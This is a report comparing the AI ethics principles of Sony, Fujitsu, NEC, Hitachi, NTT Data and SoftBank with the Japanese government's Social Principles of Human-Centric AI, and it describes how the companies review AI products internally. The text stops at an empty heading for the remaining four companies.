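# AI ethics principles at Japanese technology companies: Sony, Fujitsu, NEC, Hitachi, NTT Data and SoftBank

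## How the government and the companies came to write AI principles

AI principles are public documents in which an organisation sets out how it will develop and use artificial intelligence. Most are a page or two long and address people's rights, fairness, privacy, safety, and how far the organisation will explain its systems' decisions. Governments, companies and research bodies in many countries wrote them in the late 2010s. In Japan, the government adopted one set for the whole country, and large technology companies wrote their own.

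This report covers six of those companies. Sony makes electronics and also runs entertainment and financial businesses. Fujitsu sells computer systems and services. When it announced its principles, it had about 140,000 employees and served customers in more than 100 countries (Fujitsu, 2019). NEC supplies IT and network systems, and its products include software that identifies people by face, iris or fingerprint (NEC, 2019). NTT Data provides IT services, from consulting to outsourcing, and operates in over 50 countries (NTT DATA, 2019). Hitachi combines IT with industrial products and control systems for railways and power grids, and it reported a workforce of roughly 301,000 (Hitachi, 2021). SoftBank here means SoftBank Corp., the telecommunications operator. Its parent, the investment company SoftBank Group, attributes the AI ethics policy to SoftBank Corp.

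The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a council of ministers, adopted the government's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The Japanese original, *人間中心の AI 社会原則* (2019), is dated 29 March. The dates for Sony and SoftBank come from slides Sony presented on its AI ethics work and from SoftBank's policy page.

| Date | Who | Document | Distance from the government's text |
|---|---|---|---|
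| September 2018, updated March 2019 | Sony | Sony Group AI Ethics Guidelines | six months before |
| 13 March 2019 | Fujitsu | Fujitsu Group AI Commitment | 16 days before |
| 29 March 2019 | Japanese government | Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | |
| 2 April 2019 | NEC | NEC Group AI and Human Rights Principles | 4 days after |
| 29 May 2019 | NTT Data | NTT Data Group AI Guidelines | two months after |
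| 22 February 2021 | Hitachi | Principles guiding the ethical use of AI | almost two years after |
| 12 July 2022 (in force), revised 31 July 2026 | SoftBank Corp. | SoftBank AI Ethics Policy | over three years after |

Sony and Fujitsu published their AI principles before the government did. Sony says it later revised its guidelines to fit the group's own statement of purpose and values, although the update looks like a response to the Social Principles because it came out in the same month.

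The government drafted its principles in public, so the order of publication is weaker evidence than it seems. At a public session on 6 November 2018, officials read out a draft with the three values and seven principles that ministers adopted the following March. The Cabinet Office recorded the session in *第７回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), the minutes of the drafting council's seventh meeting. Any company that published in spring 2019 could have known for months roughly what the government's principles would contain.

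### What the government adopted

The Social Principles are part of a larger programme called Society 5.0. The term comes from the science and technology plan that the cabinet approved in January 2016, according to *Report 2021* (2021) by the Conference toward AI Network Society, an expert body at the communications ministry. It means a human-centred society in which closely linked digital and physical systems bring economic growth and also ease social problems such as ageing and rural depopulation. It is numbered 5.0 because the government counts the information society as the fourth. AI is one of the main tools for achieving this society, and that role influences the whole text of the principles. The English version, *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* from Japan's Cabinet Office, gives about as much attention to how Japan can become "AI-Ready" as to what could go wrong.

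They also declined to define AI and instead treated it as "highly complex information systems in general", on the grounds that AI techniques are rarely used alone and that no agreed definition exists.

Three values come first. Dignity means that people use AI as a tool and nobody uses it to control human behaviour for the sake of efficiency. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being. Sustainability covers climate, the environment and social disparities.

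Dignity was added late to the list of values in the government's draft AI principles. At the meeting of 5 September 2018, the officials' draft still had "Happiness" near the top. Hiroshi Maruyama of the AI company Preferred Networks objected that a system built to maximise happiness might leave people content but not free, as in the film *The Matrix*. The Japanese Cabinet Office's minutes of the meeting, *第５回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), record Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories agreeing that he could not bear such a life. Two months later, dignity was first on the list.

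The seven principles follow from the values:

1. **Human-centric.** AI must not infringe fundamental rights. People decide for themselves how to use it, and those who develop, supply and use it share responsibility for the results.
2. **Education and literacy.** Everyone should have the chance to learn the basics of AI, including how data can be biased. Policy makers and managers need an accurate understanding of it.
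3. **Privacy.** Individuals should have a real part in managing their personal data, with stronger protection for the more sensitive kinds.
4. **Security.** Society should weigh the benefits of AI against its risks and avoid depending on one system or a few.
5. **Fair competition.** No country or company should exploit a dominant position to collect data unfairly.
6. **Fairness, accountability and transparency.** AI should treat people without unjustified discrimination. They should get suitable explanations of when AI is in use, where its data came from and how anyone has checked its results.
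7. **Innovation.** Universities, companies and government should work together across borders, and the government should reform regulations that get in the way.

The drafters addressed the seven principles to society at large, and especially to legislators and administrators, so several of them call for things a company cannot do, such as reforming primary schools or repealing regulations. A separate two-paragraph passage, section 4.2, covers companies. It says that developers and business operators "should establish and comply with" their own principles, based on the government's values and social principles, and that countries should then share the results in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework".

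This is soft law, meaning guidelines and commitments that set expectations but carry no legal penalty. Section 4.2 is light even by that standard, with no deadline, no minimum content for a company's text and no one to report to. The Social Principles have also had little formal scrutiny. The OECD's policy database entry for the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, last updated in February 2024, lists the initiative as not evaluated.

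The brevity was deliberate. At the November meeting Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University, pointed out that the communications ministry had already spent a year or two on principles for developers. He proposed that the council refer to that work and concentrate on the social principles, which were new. Kitano agreed, arguing that a common view on development principles had formed and that the council had no time or reason to go over it again. The chairman, Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo, had opened the same meeting with that morning's news that the European Union was preparing strongly regulatory ethics guidelines. He thought Japan should avoid obstructing AI research and use, while making sure that some governance of AI worked.

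### Who sat on the drafting council

Kitano, the council's vice-chair, ran Sony's research subsidiary and led a task force on AI principles at Keidanren, the federation of Japan's large businesses. The appendix to the Social Principles lists him under both titles. Three more of the council's 25 people came from companies in the table: Toshio Iwamoto, an executive adviser at NTT Data; Haruo Takeda, corporate chief engineer at Hitachi; and Miho Naganuma, a manager at NEC. Nobody on the list came from Fujitsu or SoftBank Corp. Many of the rest were academics or came from public research institutes. The others included a lawyer, a doctor, an advocate for older users of technology, and people from Toyota, Yahoo Japan and an insurer.

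The appendix dates from February 2019, when most of the drafting was over, but the same four companies had seats on the predecessor council that did that work. NEC and NTT Data both sent deputies in place of their named members in September 2018. According to the attendance list in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録* (2019), all four companies were represented at the session of 28 February 2019, a month before the principles were adopted.

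The minutes show that Kitano influenced the structure of the government's principles, but not that the companies wrote the rules they later promised to follow. He had proposed splitting the text into principles for society and principles for developers and operators, and officials rebuilt the draft on those lines. Because of that split, the government's detailed demands fall on "society", while companies write their own principles. Kitano also told the council that his Keidanren task force would soon publish a parallel paper for business, which would overlap with the council's on development principles, and that he expected the two to work together. He was therefore shaping both the government's text and the business federation's during the same months in which he was speaking to the press for Sony's.

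However, the council did not simply accept what business proposed. In September 2018 a member, unnamed in the minutes, argued against adopting Keidanren's approach as it stood because it did not mention accountability, without which AI might be opaque or escape control. The sixth principle includes accountability. The minutes also do not show anyone from Sony, NEC, Hitachi or NTT Data getting a clause from a company document into the text. Saying that company principles shaped the government's would require that sort of evidence.

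In the other direction the evidence is best for NTT Data. Tsuyoshi Kitani, then the executive in charge of its technology division, gave the history in *NTTデータグループ AIガバナンスに関する取り組みについて* (2020), a set of slides on the group's AI governance. He and Iwamoto had joined the government's councils and taken part in writing its guidelines. NTT Data then grouped its own five guidelines under categories that it derived from documents by the Cabinet Office, the communications ministry, the G7 and Keidanren. Kitani also gives competitors as part of the background, since Fujitsu and NEC had begun to publish. (He includes the G20's agreement on AI principles as well, which came in June 2019, a month after NTT Data's guidelines, so it can hardly have prompted them.)

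A seat on the council explains rather little about the other companies' principles. Hitachi had a seat but published almost two years after the government, and Fujitsu, which had no seat, published before the government did. NEC issued its principles four days after ministers adopted the Social Principles, far too soon to have started from the adopted text, and its release does not mention the government's document. NEC credits a division it had set up in October 2018, which worked with other departments, industry experts and non-profit organisations. Fujitsu may still have had input through Keidanren, and Naganuma could have carried drafts back to NEC. But the texts could be similar without such contact, because everyone was reading the same older documents.

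### The older models

Sony lists four outside sources for its September 2018 guidelines. One is the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, an academic association. Another is the AI development guidelines that Japan's communications ministry issued in July 2017 as a draft for international discussion. The third is the tenets of the Partnership on AI, which American technology companies founded in 2016 to discuss the benefits and risks of AI. The last is the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers and others drew up at a conference in California in January 2017.

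Sony's principles came before the Cabinet Office's text but after the communications ministry's draft, which Sony used, so it is only partly true that Sony came before the government. Kitano was also involved in the American body, the Partnership. In November 2018 he told the council that he was about to co-chair its working group on collaboration between people and AI systems.

The example of foreign competitors also encouraged the companies to write principles. Google published its principles in June 2018, and a news report that autumn, reprinted in S&T Office Tokyo's *Sony sets out AI ethical guidelines*, described Sony as following Google and Microsoft. Fujitsu also looked abroad, surveying the policies of governments and organisations around the world. In 2018 its European laboratory became a founding partner of AI4People, a European forum on AI ethics that had started in 2017. By March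 2021 companies beyond these six had principles of their own, including the electronics maker OKI and the IT firm Nihon Unisys, according to Iwamoto (2021) in *Initiatives at NTT DATA*.

### Later guidelines and the 2025 Act

In August 2019 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications issued guidelines on using AI, which it presented as a reference for private companies writing their own principles. The economy ministry's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, dated 9 July 2021, contain 14 action targets for companies. They also include hypothetical examples of how a company might meet each target and ways to measure the gap between its principles and what it does.

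Takuya Izumi, one of the officials who led that work, explained the guidelines' legal status at a Hitachi event in October 2021. The ministry had considered rules for all industries and concluded that guidelines without legal force were better. The guidelines draw on what the ministry calls agile governance, a cycle of repeated review meant for fields where the technology and public acceptance of it are still changing. According to *AI Governance for “Trust from Society” in AI*, the account in Hitachi's technical journal, *Hitachi Hyoron*, Izumi also hoped that companies would refer to AI principles in their contracts for developing and operating AI systems. A supplier that wrote its principles into a contract would have a legal duty to its customer to follow them, but the contract would not extend that duty to the people whose faces or data the system processes.

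In April 2024 the economy and communications ministries merged their separate documents into the AI Guidelines for Business, which cover companies that develop, provide or use AI. Compliance is still voluntary. In May 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act, which mostly encourages AI research and use. The Act requires businesses to cooperate with government measures on AI, and allows the government to look into cases where AI has infringed people's rights and give guidance to those responsible. As passed, it contains no fines or other penalties.

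None of these measures makes a company's own principles binding. Breaking a promise in those principles is not an offence under the Act as passed in 2025, although the same conduct may break another law, such as one on personal data. Companies can also rewrite their promises, as SoftBank Corp. did on 31 July 2026. Under its policy, the company itself decides when national guidelines call for another revision.

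## What the published principles say

The six companies' texts are short and look much alike. All six promise fairness and some explanation of what their AI does, and most promise privacy and security. None promises fair competition, although it is one of the government's seven Social Principles. In the table, the numbers refer to items in each company's text, and "partly" means an item covers only some of the government's principle.

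| Government's principle | Sony | Fujitsu | NEC | NTT Data | Hitachi | SoftBank (2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | 1, 5 (partly) | 2, 4 | 5 (partly) | 1 | Standard II | 1 |
| Education and literacy | 7 | none | 6 (talent only) | 5 | none | 6 |
| Privacy | 4 | none | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Security | 3 | 5 (partly) | none | 4 | 6 | 4, 5 |
| Fair competition | none | none | none | none | none | none |
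| Fairness, accountability and transparency | 5, 6 | 2, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 3, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Innovation | 1, 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | Standard I (partly) | 7 |
| Added by the company | Creativity; dialogue with stakeholders | Value for customers; tracing failures | Customers' use of products; outside opinions | Long-term client relationships; universal design | Maintenance; obeying the law | Restricting use; responding to incidents |
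| Latest known state | Same seven headings in October 2022 | Same five promises in 2026 | 2019 text in use in July 2026 | 2019 text in use in July 2026 | 2021 text in use in November 2025 | Revised in July 2026 |

Sony and Fujitsu published their principles before the government did, so for them the table measures overlap, not compliance. Many of the matches are also loose. Under the government's security principle, for instance, society should avoid depending on one AI system or a few. The companies mostly promise to keep intruders out and systems running, and none of them warns against such dependence, perhaps because they sell AI systems.

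The six companies' principles omit fair competition, although any company could easily promise not to exploit a dominant position to collect data. JEITA (2022), the trade association of Japan's electronics and IT industries, collected its members' AI policies, and the items it lists for Panasonic, Mitsubishi Electric and Ricoh do not cover competition either. The older principles used as models may explain the omission. *Principles for AI*, by the IT consultant Roger Clarke (2019), brings together 22 sets of principles, including three that Sony used: the Asilomar principles, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's guidelines and the communications ministry's 2017 draft. None of the three has an item on fair competition. The omission is not evidence that the companies collect data unfairly, and competition law applies to them whatever their principles contain.

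The companies can mean different things by the same word. For SoftBank, a human-centred approach means that people should use AI "only as a decision-making aid". Fujitsu promises to protect human choice over what AI suggests. In its white paper, Hitachi (2021) welcomes AI that learns experts' unwritten knowledge and then makes advanced decisions autonomously. Its human-centric standard requires such decisions to respect individual rights. Hitachi also says in the white paper that people must be able to intervene when necessary, and leaves open whether AI alone should decide matters of life and dignity, but its principles include neither point. A system that makes decisions by itself could therefore meet Hitachi's standard but not SoftBank's.

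### Fujitsu's derivation from medical ethics

Fujitsu published the most detailed account of how it arrived at its principles. In *Initiatives for AI Ethics*, a paper in the company's technical journal, Nakata, Araki and colleagues (2020) define AI ethics as the rules that AI must follow when it works with people. They adapted this from the Japanese Nursing Association's definition of ethics and compare AI to a nurse caring for patients. They wanted a clear reason for each principle ("objectivity") and a set without gaps ("comprehensiveness"). They relied on AI4People, a European forum that Fujitsu helped found, for both.

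AI4People started later than most such groups and could compare what already existed. It took six sets of principles, among them the Asilomar principles and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, and reduced them to five principles. (Sony used both of those sources too, which helps to explain why the two companies' texts are similar.) The first four come from biomedical ethics. In Nakata and colleagues' summary, they are:

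- Beneficence: AI should serve human well-being, including a sustainable and fair society to which everyone has equal access.
- Non-maleficence: AI should not harm people, whether physically or by damaging their dignity, freedom, privacy or security.
- Autonomy: human judgment comes before AI's. People may ask for reasons and refuse to obey. Only the person concerned can hand a decision to AI, and that person can take it back at any time.
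- Justice: the benefits should reach everyone without discrimination, and there should be compensation for damage.

The fifth principle, explicability, is specific to AI. In medicine it is part of autonomy, because a patient decides after a doctor has explained the treatment. Nakata and colleagues treat it separately on the grounds that people cannot assume an AI system shares their values, the way they might assume a doctor does. Explicability requires a plain explanation of the AI's reasons, a way to reconstruct what went wrong, and access for outside auditors.

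Fujitsu then set the five principles against five groups of stakeholders in a matrix of 25 cells, and wrote its promises to fill them.

| Stakeholders | Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice | Explicability |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Promise 1: provide value to customers and society | Promise 5: transparency and accountability |
| People | Promise 2: human-centric AI (beneficence, non-maleficence, justice). Promise 4: respect for people's decision making (autonomy) | Promise 5 |
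| Society | Promise 3: a sustainable society (mainly beneficence) | Promise 5 |
| Shareholders | No promise; Fujitsu contributes by issuing suitable ethics guidelines | No promise |
| Employees | No promise; specific internal rules cover them | No promise |

The ten cells for shareholders and employees contain no promises. The entry for shareholders is circular, since Fujitsu meets its duty to them by publishing the guidelines. The entry for employees refers to specific rules on AI ethics, but Nakata and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Fujitsu had not yet drawn up the rules its staff would use to make decisions in their work. Such rules would tell employees how to treat other people, but would not necessarily protect employees whom Fujitsu assesses with AI. The published promises protect those employees only if "people" in the second row includes staff.

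Fujitsu's published commitment omits some of AI4People's demands. It promises neither compensation for damage nor third-party audits. Fujitsu said it would "seek appropriate measures" to trace the causes and effects of a serious failure, and that it would set up a committee including outside experts to survey the commitment. The word "privacy" is also missing from the commitment. Nakata and colleagues count privacy as part of promise 2, but that promise refers only to fairness and safety.

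Nakata and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that agreement with long-accepted medical principles guarantees that the five promises are objective and complete. The medical principles do give most of the promises a recognisable basis, which few other companies can offer. But a patient can usually agree to treatment or refuse it, while an AI system may process data about people who have never heard of its maker. Promise 1 also has more to do with Fujitsu's business than with medicine. Nakata and colleagues are open about the commercial side. They point out that in September 2018 the Canadian government began to make ethics-based criteria a condition for AI suppliers, and they expect other buyers to do the same.

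According to a paper on Fujitsu's AI commitment, the company could not yet achieve everything in it and should revise it as technology and public acceptance changed. The same five points were still on Fujitsu's website in 2026.

### What the other five companies stress

The first item in Sony's guidelines is about supporting creative lifestyles and offering new kinds of *kando*, a Japanese word for being emotionally moved. The second lists creators beside customers among the people whose concerns Sony will consider. This emphasis on creativity suits a company with a large entertainment business. The preamble on the OECD's *Sony Group AI Ethics Guidelines* page likewise starts from Sony's stated purpose to "Fill the world with emotion". In the third item, Sony acknowledges that AI may reach its results by statistical or probabilistic methods, and undertakes to design whole systems with that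 in mind. None of the other five companies makes this point. Sony's privacy item covers only customers' personal data, so it leaves out, for example, a stranger whom a customer films.

NEC put human rights in the title of its principles and tells employees to treat respect for human rights as the highest priority at every stage of business. Nearly every item in NEC (2019) also covers biometric data, because "AI utilization", the phrase used throughout, is defined to include the use of "biometrics and other data" as well as AI itself. NEC's promise against unfair discrimination therefore applies to face recognition too. None of the other five texts mentions biometrics. However, NEC gives no specific rules on matters such as when to ask for consent or how long to keep an image of a face, and its privacy item is a single sentence of ten words. Its boldest promise is to ensure that its customers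 and partners use its AI products in a way that respects human rights, which makes NEC answerable for what other organisations do after a sale. According to NEC's current web page, *AI and Human Rights*, the 2019 principles are still the basis for its internal rules and training.

Hitachi's *Principles guiding the ethical use of AI in Social Innovation Business* (2021) has one standard of conduct for each of three stages in the life of a system. In planning, the company checks that there is an appropriate reason to use AI. In implementation, it respects individual rights and verifies that the AI works as intended. In maintenance, it keeps the AI acceptable as society and the environment change. Seven items apply at all three stages: safety, privacy, fairness, proper use, transparency, security and compliance with the law.

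Hitachi's principles for the maintenance stage reflect the kind of equipment it makes. A power or water system may run around the clock for 10 to 20 years or longer, with few chances to change anything, whereas operators of an ordinary IT service can revise its AI fairly often. An AI that keeps learning could change a lot over those years. In its white paper, Hitachi therefore suggests training such systems on data that is unlikely to go out of date and limiting how far their decisions can change as they learn. It also calls for fail-safe mechanisms for when the AI makes a wrong decision.

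The government left AI undefined, but Hitachi defined it as a module or system that can independently change its output or method based on what it has learned. This definition excludes automation with fixed rules, however much harm it might do.

Hitachi also planned to revise its principles about every six months. In November 2025, Hitachi's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure under a G7 scheme, still linked to the February 2021 text. The planned schedule would have produced about nine revisions by then. Hitachi may have changed its internal checklists instead, but the published principles would not show this.

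NTT Data's text is the most promotional of the six. NTT DATA (2019) wants to apply AI to problems such as labour shortages, create new value with clients, and improve understanding of AI "in order to accelerate its acceptance". The guidelines do not address the possibility that people who understand AI better may want less of it. NTT Data also makes some practical promises, including to make data easier to trace and to follow universal design, which means making services usable by people with different abilities.

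SoftBank's policy is built around happiness, in line with the company's motto, and it has changed the most. The 2022 version had six items. In July 2026 SoftBank added a seventh on innovation, which includes making AI systems work with one another. It also made the older items more concrete, and now promises to involve people at each stage from design to use, keep records of its reviews, restrict the use of AI where the risks require it, monitor systems after they go into operation, and respond promptly to incidents. The 2022 text listed women first among its examples of groups that are not readily apparent in common data. The 2026 text mentions only racial and sexual minorities there, although gender is still on the list of grounds on which SoftBank says it will not discriminate. Both English versions are unofficial translations, so the missing word is weaker evidence of a policy change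 than the new commitments are.

### How specific the promises are

Hitachi uses the word "endeavor" in the first six of its seven items. The seventh is an unqualified promise to obey the law, which Hitachi must do anyway. NTT Data will make "reasonable efforts" to present AI decisions in a form people can understand, and Sony will "strive" to capture the reasoning behind them. Some of this caution is fair. Hitachi admits in its white paper that showing how an AI system arrived at its output is extremely difficult, so a company could not keep a promise to explain every output. But cautious verbs make a breach very hard to prove, because the company only has to show that it tried. It is easier to hold NEC to its promise to "ensure" proper use by customers.

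None of the six companies names a prohibited use of AI. Google did in June 2018, when it said it would not develop AI for weapons or for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, but it said in the same text that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. Sony's guidelines, published three months later, mention no specific areas. Sony's Kitano told the press that the company had long kept out of arms development, according to the article reprinted by S&T Office Tokyo.

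Kitano's answer may well be accurate, but Sony could reverse its long-standing practice on arms without changing its AI guidelines. A written pledge is harder to abandon quietly. When Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue in February 2025, including those for weapons and surveillance, anyone comparing the old and new texts could see the change.

Two of the companies have firmer limits outside their principles. Fujitsu states on its AI ethics page that it discontinues the development or use of any system that the EU AI Act would prohibit. This gives Fujitsu a list of forbidden uses, though European legislators wrote the list and can change it. On *AI Ethics and Governance*, a web page about its internal procedures, SoftBank describes a four-level risk scale with "Prohibited" as the top level, but does not say which uses belong in that level.

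For a broader comparison of such texts, Clarke drew up 50 principles for responsible AI from 30 documents, including the 22 in his sourcebook. He then counted how many of the 50 each of the 22 reflected at least modestly. Sony scored 11, ahead of Google and IBM with 7 each and Microsoft with 5. The European Commission's guidelines of April 2019 scored 37. Sony was the only one of the six Japanese companies in the sourcebook.

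Sony's lead over Microsoft does not mean much. Clarke's entry for Microsoft consists of six one-line statements, while Sony wrote a paragraph for each of its items and so had more chances to touch on one of the 50. The Commission had even more chances, because it published detailed requirements and guidance on assessing whether a system meets them. It was also advising other organisations, not making promises about its own products. Clarke's list also favours documents that resemble the ones he built it from. Because a modest mention is enough to score, a company that will "strive" for transparency gets the same credit as one that guarantees it. In Clarke's view, companies and governments published these documents largely to calm public fears, and none of them places an enforceable obligation on anyone.

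## How the companies say they applied their principles

Almost everything the public knows about how the six companies apply their AI principles comes from the companies themselves, which describe their procedures in sustainability reports, slides for the government and voluntary reports to the OECD. These accounts are fairly good evidence that the procedures exist, because a company would gain little by telling a ministry about a committee it doesn't have. They cannot show how often a procedure changed a decision, because a review that approves every product can follow the same flow chart as a review that stops a tenth of them.

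Fujitsu, NEC, SoftBank Corp. and Hitachi each filed a report with the OECD in 2025. The OECD says on its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page that it does not review or verify what companies submit. The page also lists new reports from Fujitsu, NEC, Hitachi and NTT Data's parent company, dated 2 October 2026. Sony is not on the list.

### A Sony product under review

Sony set up an AI ethics committee in 2019. The chief executive names its chair, the chair appoints the members, and business units send staff to its working groups. In 2023 slides for the Cabinet Office, Sony says it also decided in 2019 to assess every product that uses AI. It first tried assessments on real cases. In earlier company slides, Sony researcher Masahiro Fujita described these trials as a way to find out what the rules had to cover.

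The regular assessments began in 2021, when Sony added them to the quality management system for its electronics business, the set of documented checks applied to a product from planning to sale. The system already covered legal compliance, privacy, security and human rights. Including the ethics review was sensible because product teams have to go through the system anyway and could more easily avoid a separate panel.

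In slides for the communications ministry, Sony lists what the assessment covers under each of its seven guidelines:

| Guideline | What the assessment covers |
|---|---|
| Better lives and a better society | Whether society would accept the purpose |
| Dialogue with stakeholders | Telling people about possible losses as well as benefits; accountability |
| Safe products and services | Recognition errors, misuse and abuse; physical and mental harm; security weaknesses |
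| Privacy | Protecting personal data, including against attempts to extract it |
| Fairness | Bias connected with sensitive attributes; consideration for different groups |
| Transparency | Descriptions of the data and the model; the grounds for a decision |
| Developing AI and people | Work on the technology and its uses; staff training |

Sony's robot dog, aibo, can recognise up to 100 faces, according to Nikkei's *Is that artificial intelligence ethical?* (2020). A reviewer of such a product would want to know what happens when it mistakes one person for another, whether it recognises some groups of people less reliably, and whether an outsider could access the stored faces. Sony says it already assessed such risks for the original 1999 robot dog as part of ordinary quality assurance.

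Sony also lists the records it expects. A model card describes the AI model and its performance, and a data card describes what the data contains and how the company obtained it. A transparency note explains the conditions of use and the errors a user should expect. Logs should allow investigators to reconstruct a failure. After an incident, Sony intends to find the cause, establish who is responsible, explain what happened and, if necessary, apologise and pay compensation. The slide describing these measures is far more concrete than the published guidelines, but an injured customer could hardly rely on it.

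What happens to a product that fails review is less clear. Nikkei reported in December 2020, before the regular reviews started, that the committee would have the power to halt development, even at a late stage, and that Sony could recall products it had already sold. In its 2023 slides, Sony describes a milder role, in which the committee considers in advance whether a use of AI fits the guidelines, then offers recommendations and support. Both accounts may be right, because the slides also show the chief executive delegating authority to the committee, but the explicit claim that the committee can stop a product comes from Nikkei.

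Sony's slides give one number, over 100 assessments in 2022, but do not name any product that the company changed or stopped after a review. Without knowing how many products needed an assessment or how many changed because of one, a reader can't tell whether the committee is strict.

Sony planned for finance and entertainment to follow electronics. It described this plan in almost the same words in two sets of slides about two years apart, so progress may have been slow. By January 2025 Alice Xiang, who leads the group's work on AI ethics, was overseeing AI ethics governance across all Sony business units, according to Sony AI (2025), the group's research company. Loan models and cameras may still go through different checks.

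The ethics staff also help set rules for AI that employees use. They worked with the security, privacy and legal departments on an in-house chat application, which had 50,000 active users at 210 group companies in August 2025, according to New Breeze (2025), a telecommunications journal.

### The argument over disclosure

In the June 2021 *Fortune* newsletter *Sony believes this is key for its A.I. future*, Vanian (2021) used Sony as an example in criticizing companies that want publicity for their ethics research but do not want to reveal the business decisions it affects. Vanian wrote that this secrecy is one reason people distrust corporate AI ethics. Sony was still debating how much of its internal work to share. Xiang, then a senior research scientist at Sony AI, acknowledged that the work could in theory lead Sony to abandon products, but she did not want to have to "point a finger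 at someone" in public over an unethical one. She said Sony was acting early and voluntarily to stay competitive in the long term, and aimed to build ethics into products before their launch.

Xiang has a point about naming products. Engineers who expect public blame will tell a reviewer less, and the review depends on what they say. But Sony could publish how many products it assessed, changed and abandoned each year without identifying any of them, and this would answer much of Vanian's complaint.

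### Sony's image dataset

Sony has been more open with its research. In November 2025 Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a collection of photographs for testing whether computer vision systems treat people fairly. It contains 10,318 images of over 1,900 people from more than 80 countries and territories, according to Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*. That averages about five images per person and 24 people per country, enough to compare large groups but too few to say much about most single countries. Sony AI paid the participants and told them about the project's risks before they consented.

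According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), the labels describe the people in the images, the camera's hardware and software, the lighting and the distance from the camera. If a system makes more mistakes with one group, its developer can therefore check whether poor light or a particular camera is part of the reason.

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, a paper in *Nature*, compares FHIBE with 27 older datasets used to test fairness. Most consist of images scraped from the internet or derive from datasets that do. The creators of seven had withdrawn them. Only four include any mention that the people pictured consented, and two of those lack details of how. A third, Dollar Street, includes an explanation of its consent process, but AI development was not among its listed purposes. The datasets with the most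 detailed pixel labels contain little demographic information, and none of it comes from the people pictured.

Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* summed this up by saying that none of today's datasets "fully passed". This is a little misleading, because FHIBE tests AI models. The comparison with other datasets looks at how they were made, using criteria that Sony's researchers chose.

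Sony's assessments covered bias from 2021, yet when Xiang released the FHIBE dataset, she said "there wasn't any good ethical fairness benchmark" for checking vision models. In *Behind the Paper*, she wrote that developers had to use datasets of doubtful origin or not test for bias at all. Sony's product teams presumably faced the same choice for about four years.

Sony's business units now have a better dataset for testing their products, and probably some encouragement to use it. Alice Xiang led the dataset project, and AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) gives her title as Global Head of AI Governance at Sony Group. But the dataset's release does not show which units test their products with it, or how those products score.

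### Fujitsu's outside committee

Fujitsu went to outsiders for advice. In September 2019 it set up the Fujitsu Group External Advisory Committee on AI Ethics, with Junichi Tsujii as chair. Tsujii works on computational linguistics and directed the AI research centre at a national institute. The others whom Fujitsu (2019) named were:

- Yuko Kimijima, a professor of intellectual property law
- Hiroko Kuniya, a journalist and former television presenter
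- Takanori Takebe, a doctor who specialises in regenerative medicine
- Kumiko Bandou, a former head of the Consumer Affairs Agency
- Takakazu Yumoto, an ecologist, at first as an invited expert

Fujitsu's website lists the same six people in 2026. They must know the company's record well by now, but they may be less critical of it than others would be, because Fujitsu chose them and has kept them for seven years.

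Fujitsu's committee has no formal power over the people who run the company and cannot block a project. In a December 2023 white paper, Fujitsu explains that the members do not review individual AI systems. They discuss a theme while the president and other managers observe, and Fujitsu then compiles their recommendations and shares them with the board. The committee now meets twice a year, and the chief executive and the non-executive chairman take part in the discussions.

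In early 2020 the committee discussed using AI to look after employees' mental health. It concluded that nobody should rely on the AI's predictions alone and that experts in psychology and medicine should help make the judgments. This was useful advice on a subject where Fujitsu's published commitment is weak.

Fujitsu credits the committee with two larger changes. In early 2020, members said that Fujitsu should specify the fields in which it would and would not provide AI. In fiscal year 2022, the company wrote a Basic Policy for AI Ethics, which allows it to provide AI only for uses that do not violate human rights. The policy came at least two years after the members' advice, and Fujitsu produced it by rearranging existing internal rules, so the committee's influence is hard to measure. Fujitsu calls the policy a minimum standard for its staff, but also says that such guidelines should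 support decisions rather than be "strongly binding rules".

The other change concerns project reviews. In September 2022 members recommended a clearance process, with projects "not proceeding to the next stage without permission". Fujitsu responded with a procedure for all AI systems in its Japanese group companies:

1. At the planning stage, the project manager, who may be a salesperson or an engineer, fills in a risk sheet.
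2. A low-risk project goes ahead with a self-check list, which staff should use again as the project develops.
3. The manager of a medium- or high-risk project must consult an internal desk, the Human Centric AI Working Group, which dates from 2020 and draws on technical, legal and sustainability staff.
4. If serious risks remain, the desk can send the project back for reconsideration.

Fujitsu's own staff could block a project, but a project reached them only if its manager had filled in the sheet honestly. The company said it had promoted more than 6,000 AI services since 2019 but did not say how many projects the desk had sent back.

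The written rules have since become stricter. Fujitsu told the OECD in an April 2025 report that its quality assurance process in Japan includes an "AI Ethics Check". Sony had similarly made its assessments part of quality assurance four years earlier. By 2026 every AI business has to go through Fujitsu's check, and the company says it rejects those that cannot reduce the risks its internal experts identify. "AI Ethics Leaders" are responsible for the checks in their own regions.

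Fujitsu's AI Ethics and Governance Office has coordinated this work since February 2022. Before then, the research, business and legal teams shared it. In Fujitsu's *AI ethics governance makes a prosperous future*, the head of the office, Arahori, explains that the company placed the office in the corporate division so that responsibility for ethics would not fall only on developers and business units. Arahori also argues that a single set of rules would be inefficient for a company with such varied customers.

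The office published the 2023 white paper, which Fujitsu updated in March 2026. It includes the company's summary of the advice but not the minutes. The white paper is also marketing, because it invites companies interested in AI governance services to contact the office.

### The other four companies

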